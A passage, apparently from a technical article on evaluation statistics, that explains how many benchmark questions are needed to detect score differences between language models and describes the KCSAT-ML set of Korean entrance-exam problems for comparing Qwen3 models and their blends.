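Tokens are better spent on new questions than on more answers to the same ones. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 785 answers per model with one answer per question, but about 10,700 with 64 answers per question. Repeated sampling makes sense when there are no more suitable questions, as with AIME. Under these assumptions, a test with 30 questions can't reliably detect a general difference below 11 points, however many answers the models generate. For neighbouring blends as closely related as Wang's two training runs, the limit would be nearer 4 points. The smallest numbers of questions in the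 table are slightly too low, for the reasons that Bowyer and colleagues give.

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) provides a larger set of hard questions, with 339 problems from Korea's national university entrance exam, each with its error rate among the students who took it. When allowed to reason, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 62.2% with 4,063 tokens per answer, and the Thinking model scored 74.0% with 7,678. These parents are far enough apart that an evaluator could measure a curve between them and, with eight answers per question, detect differences of about 4 points between blends. The evaluator could also use the student error rates to divide the questions by difficulty without using either parent's answers.
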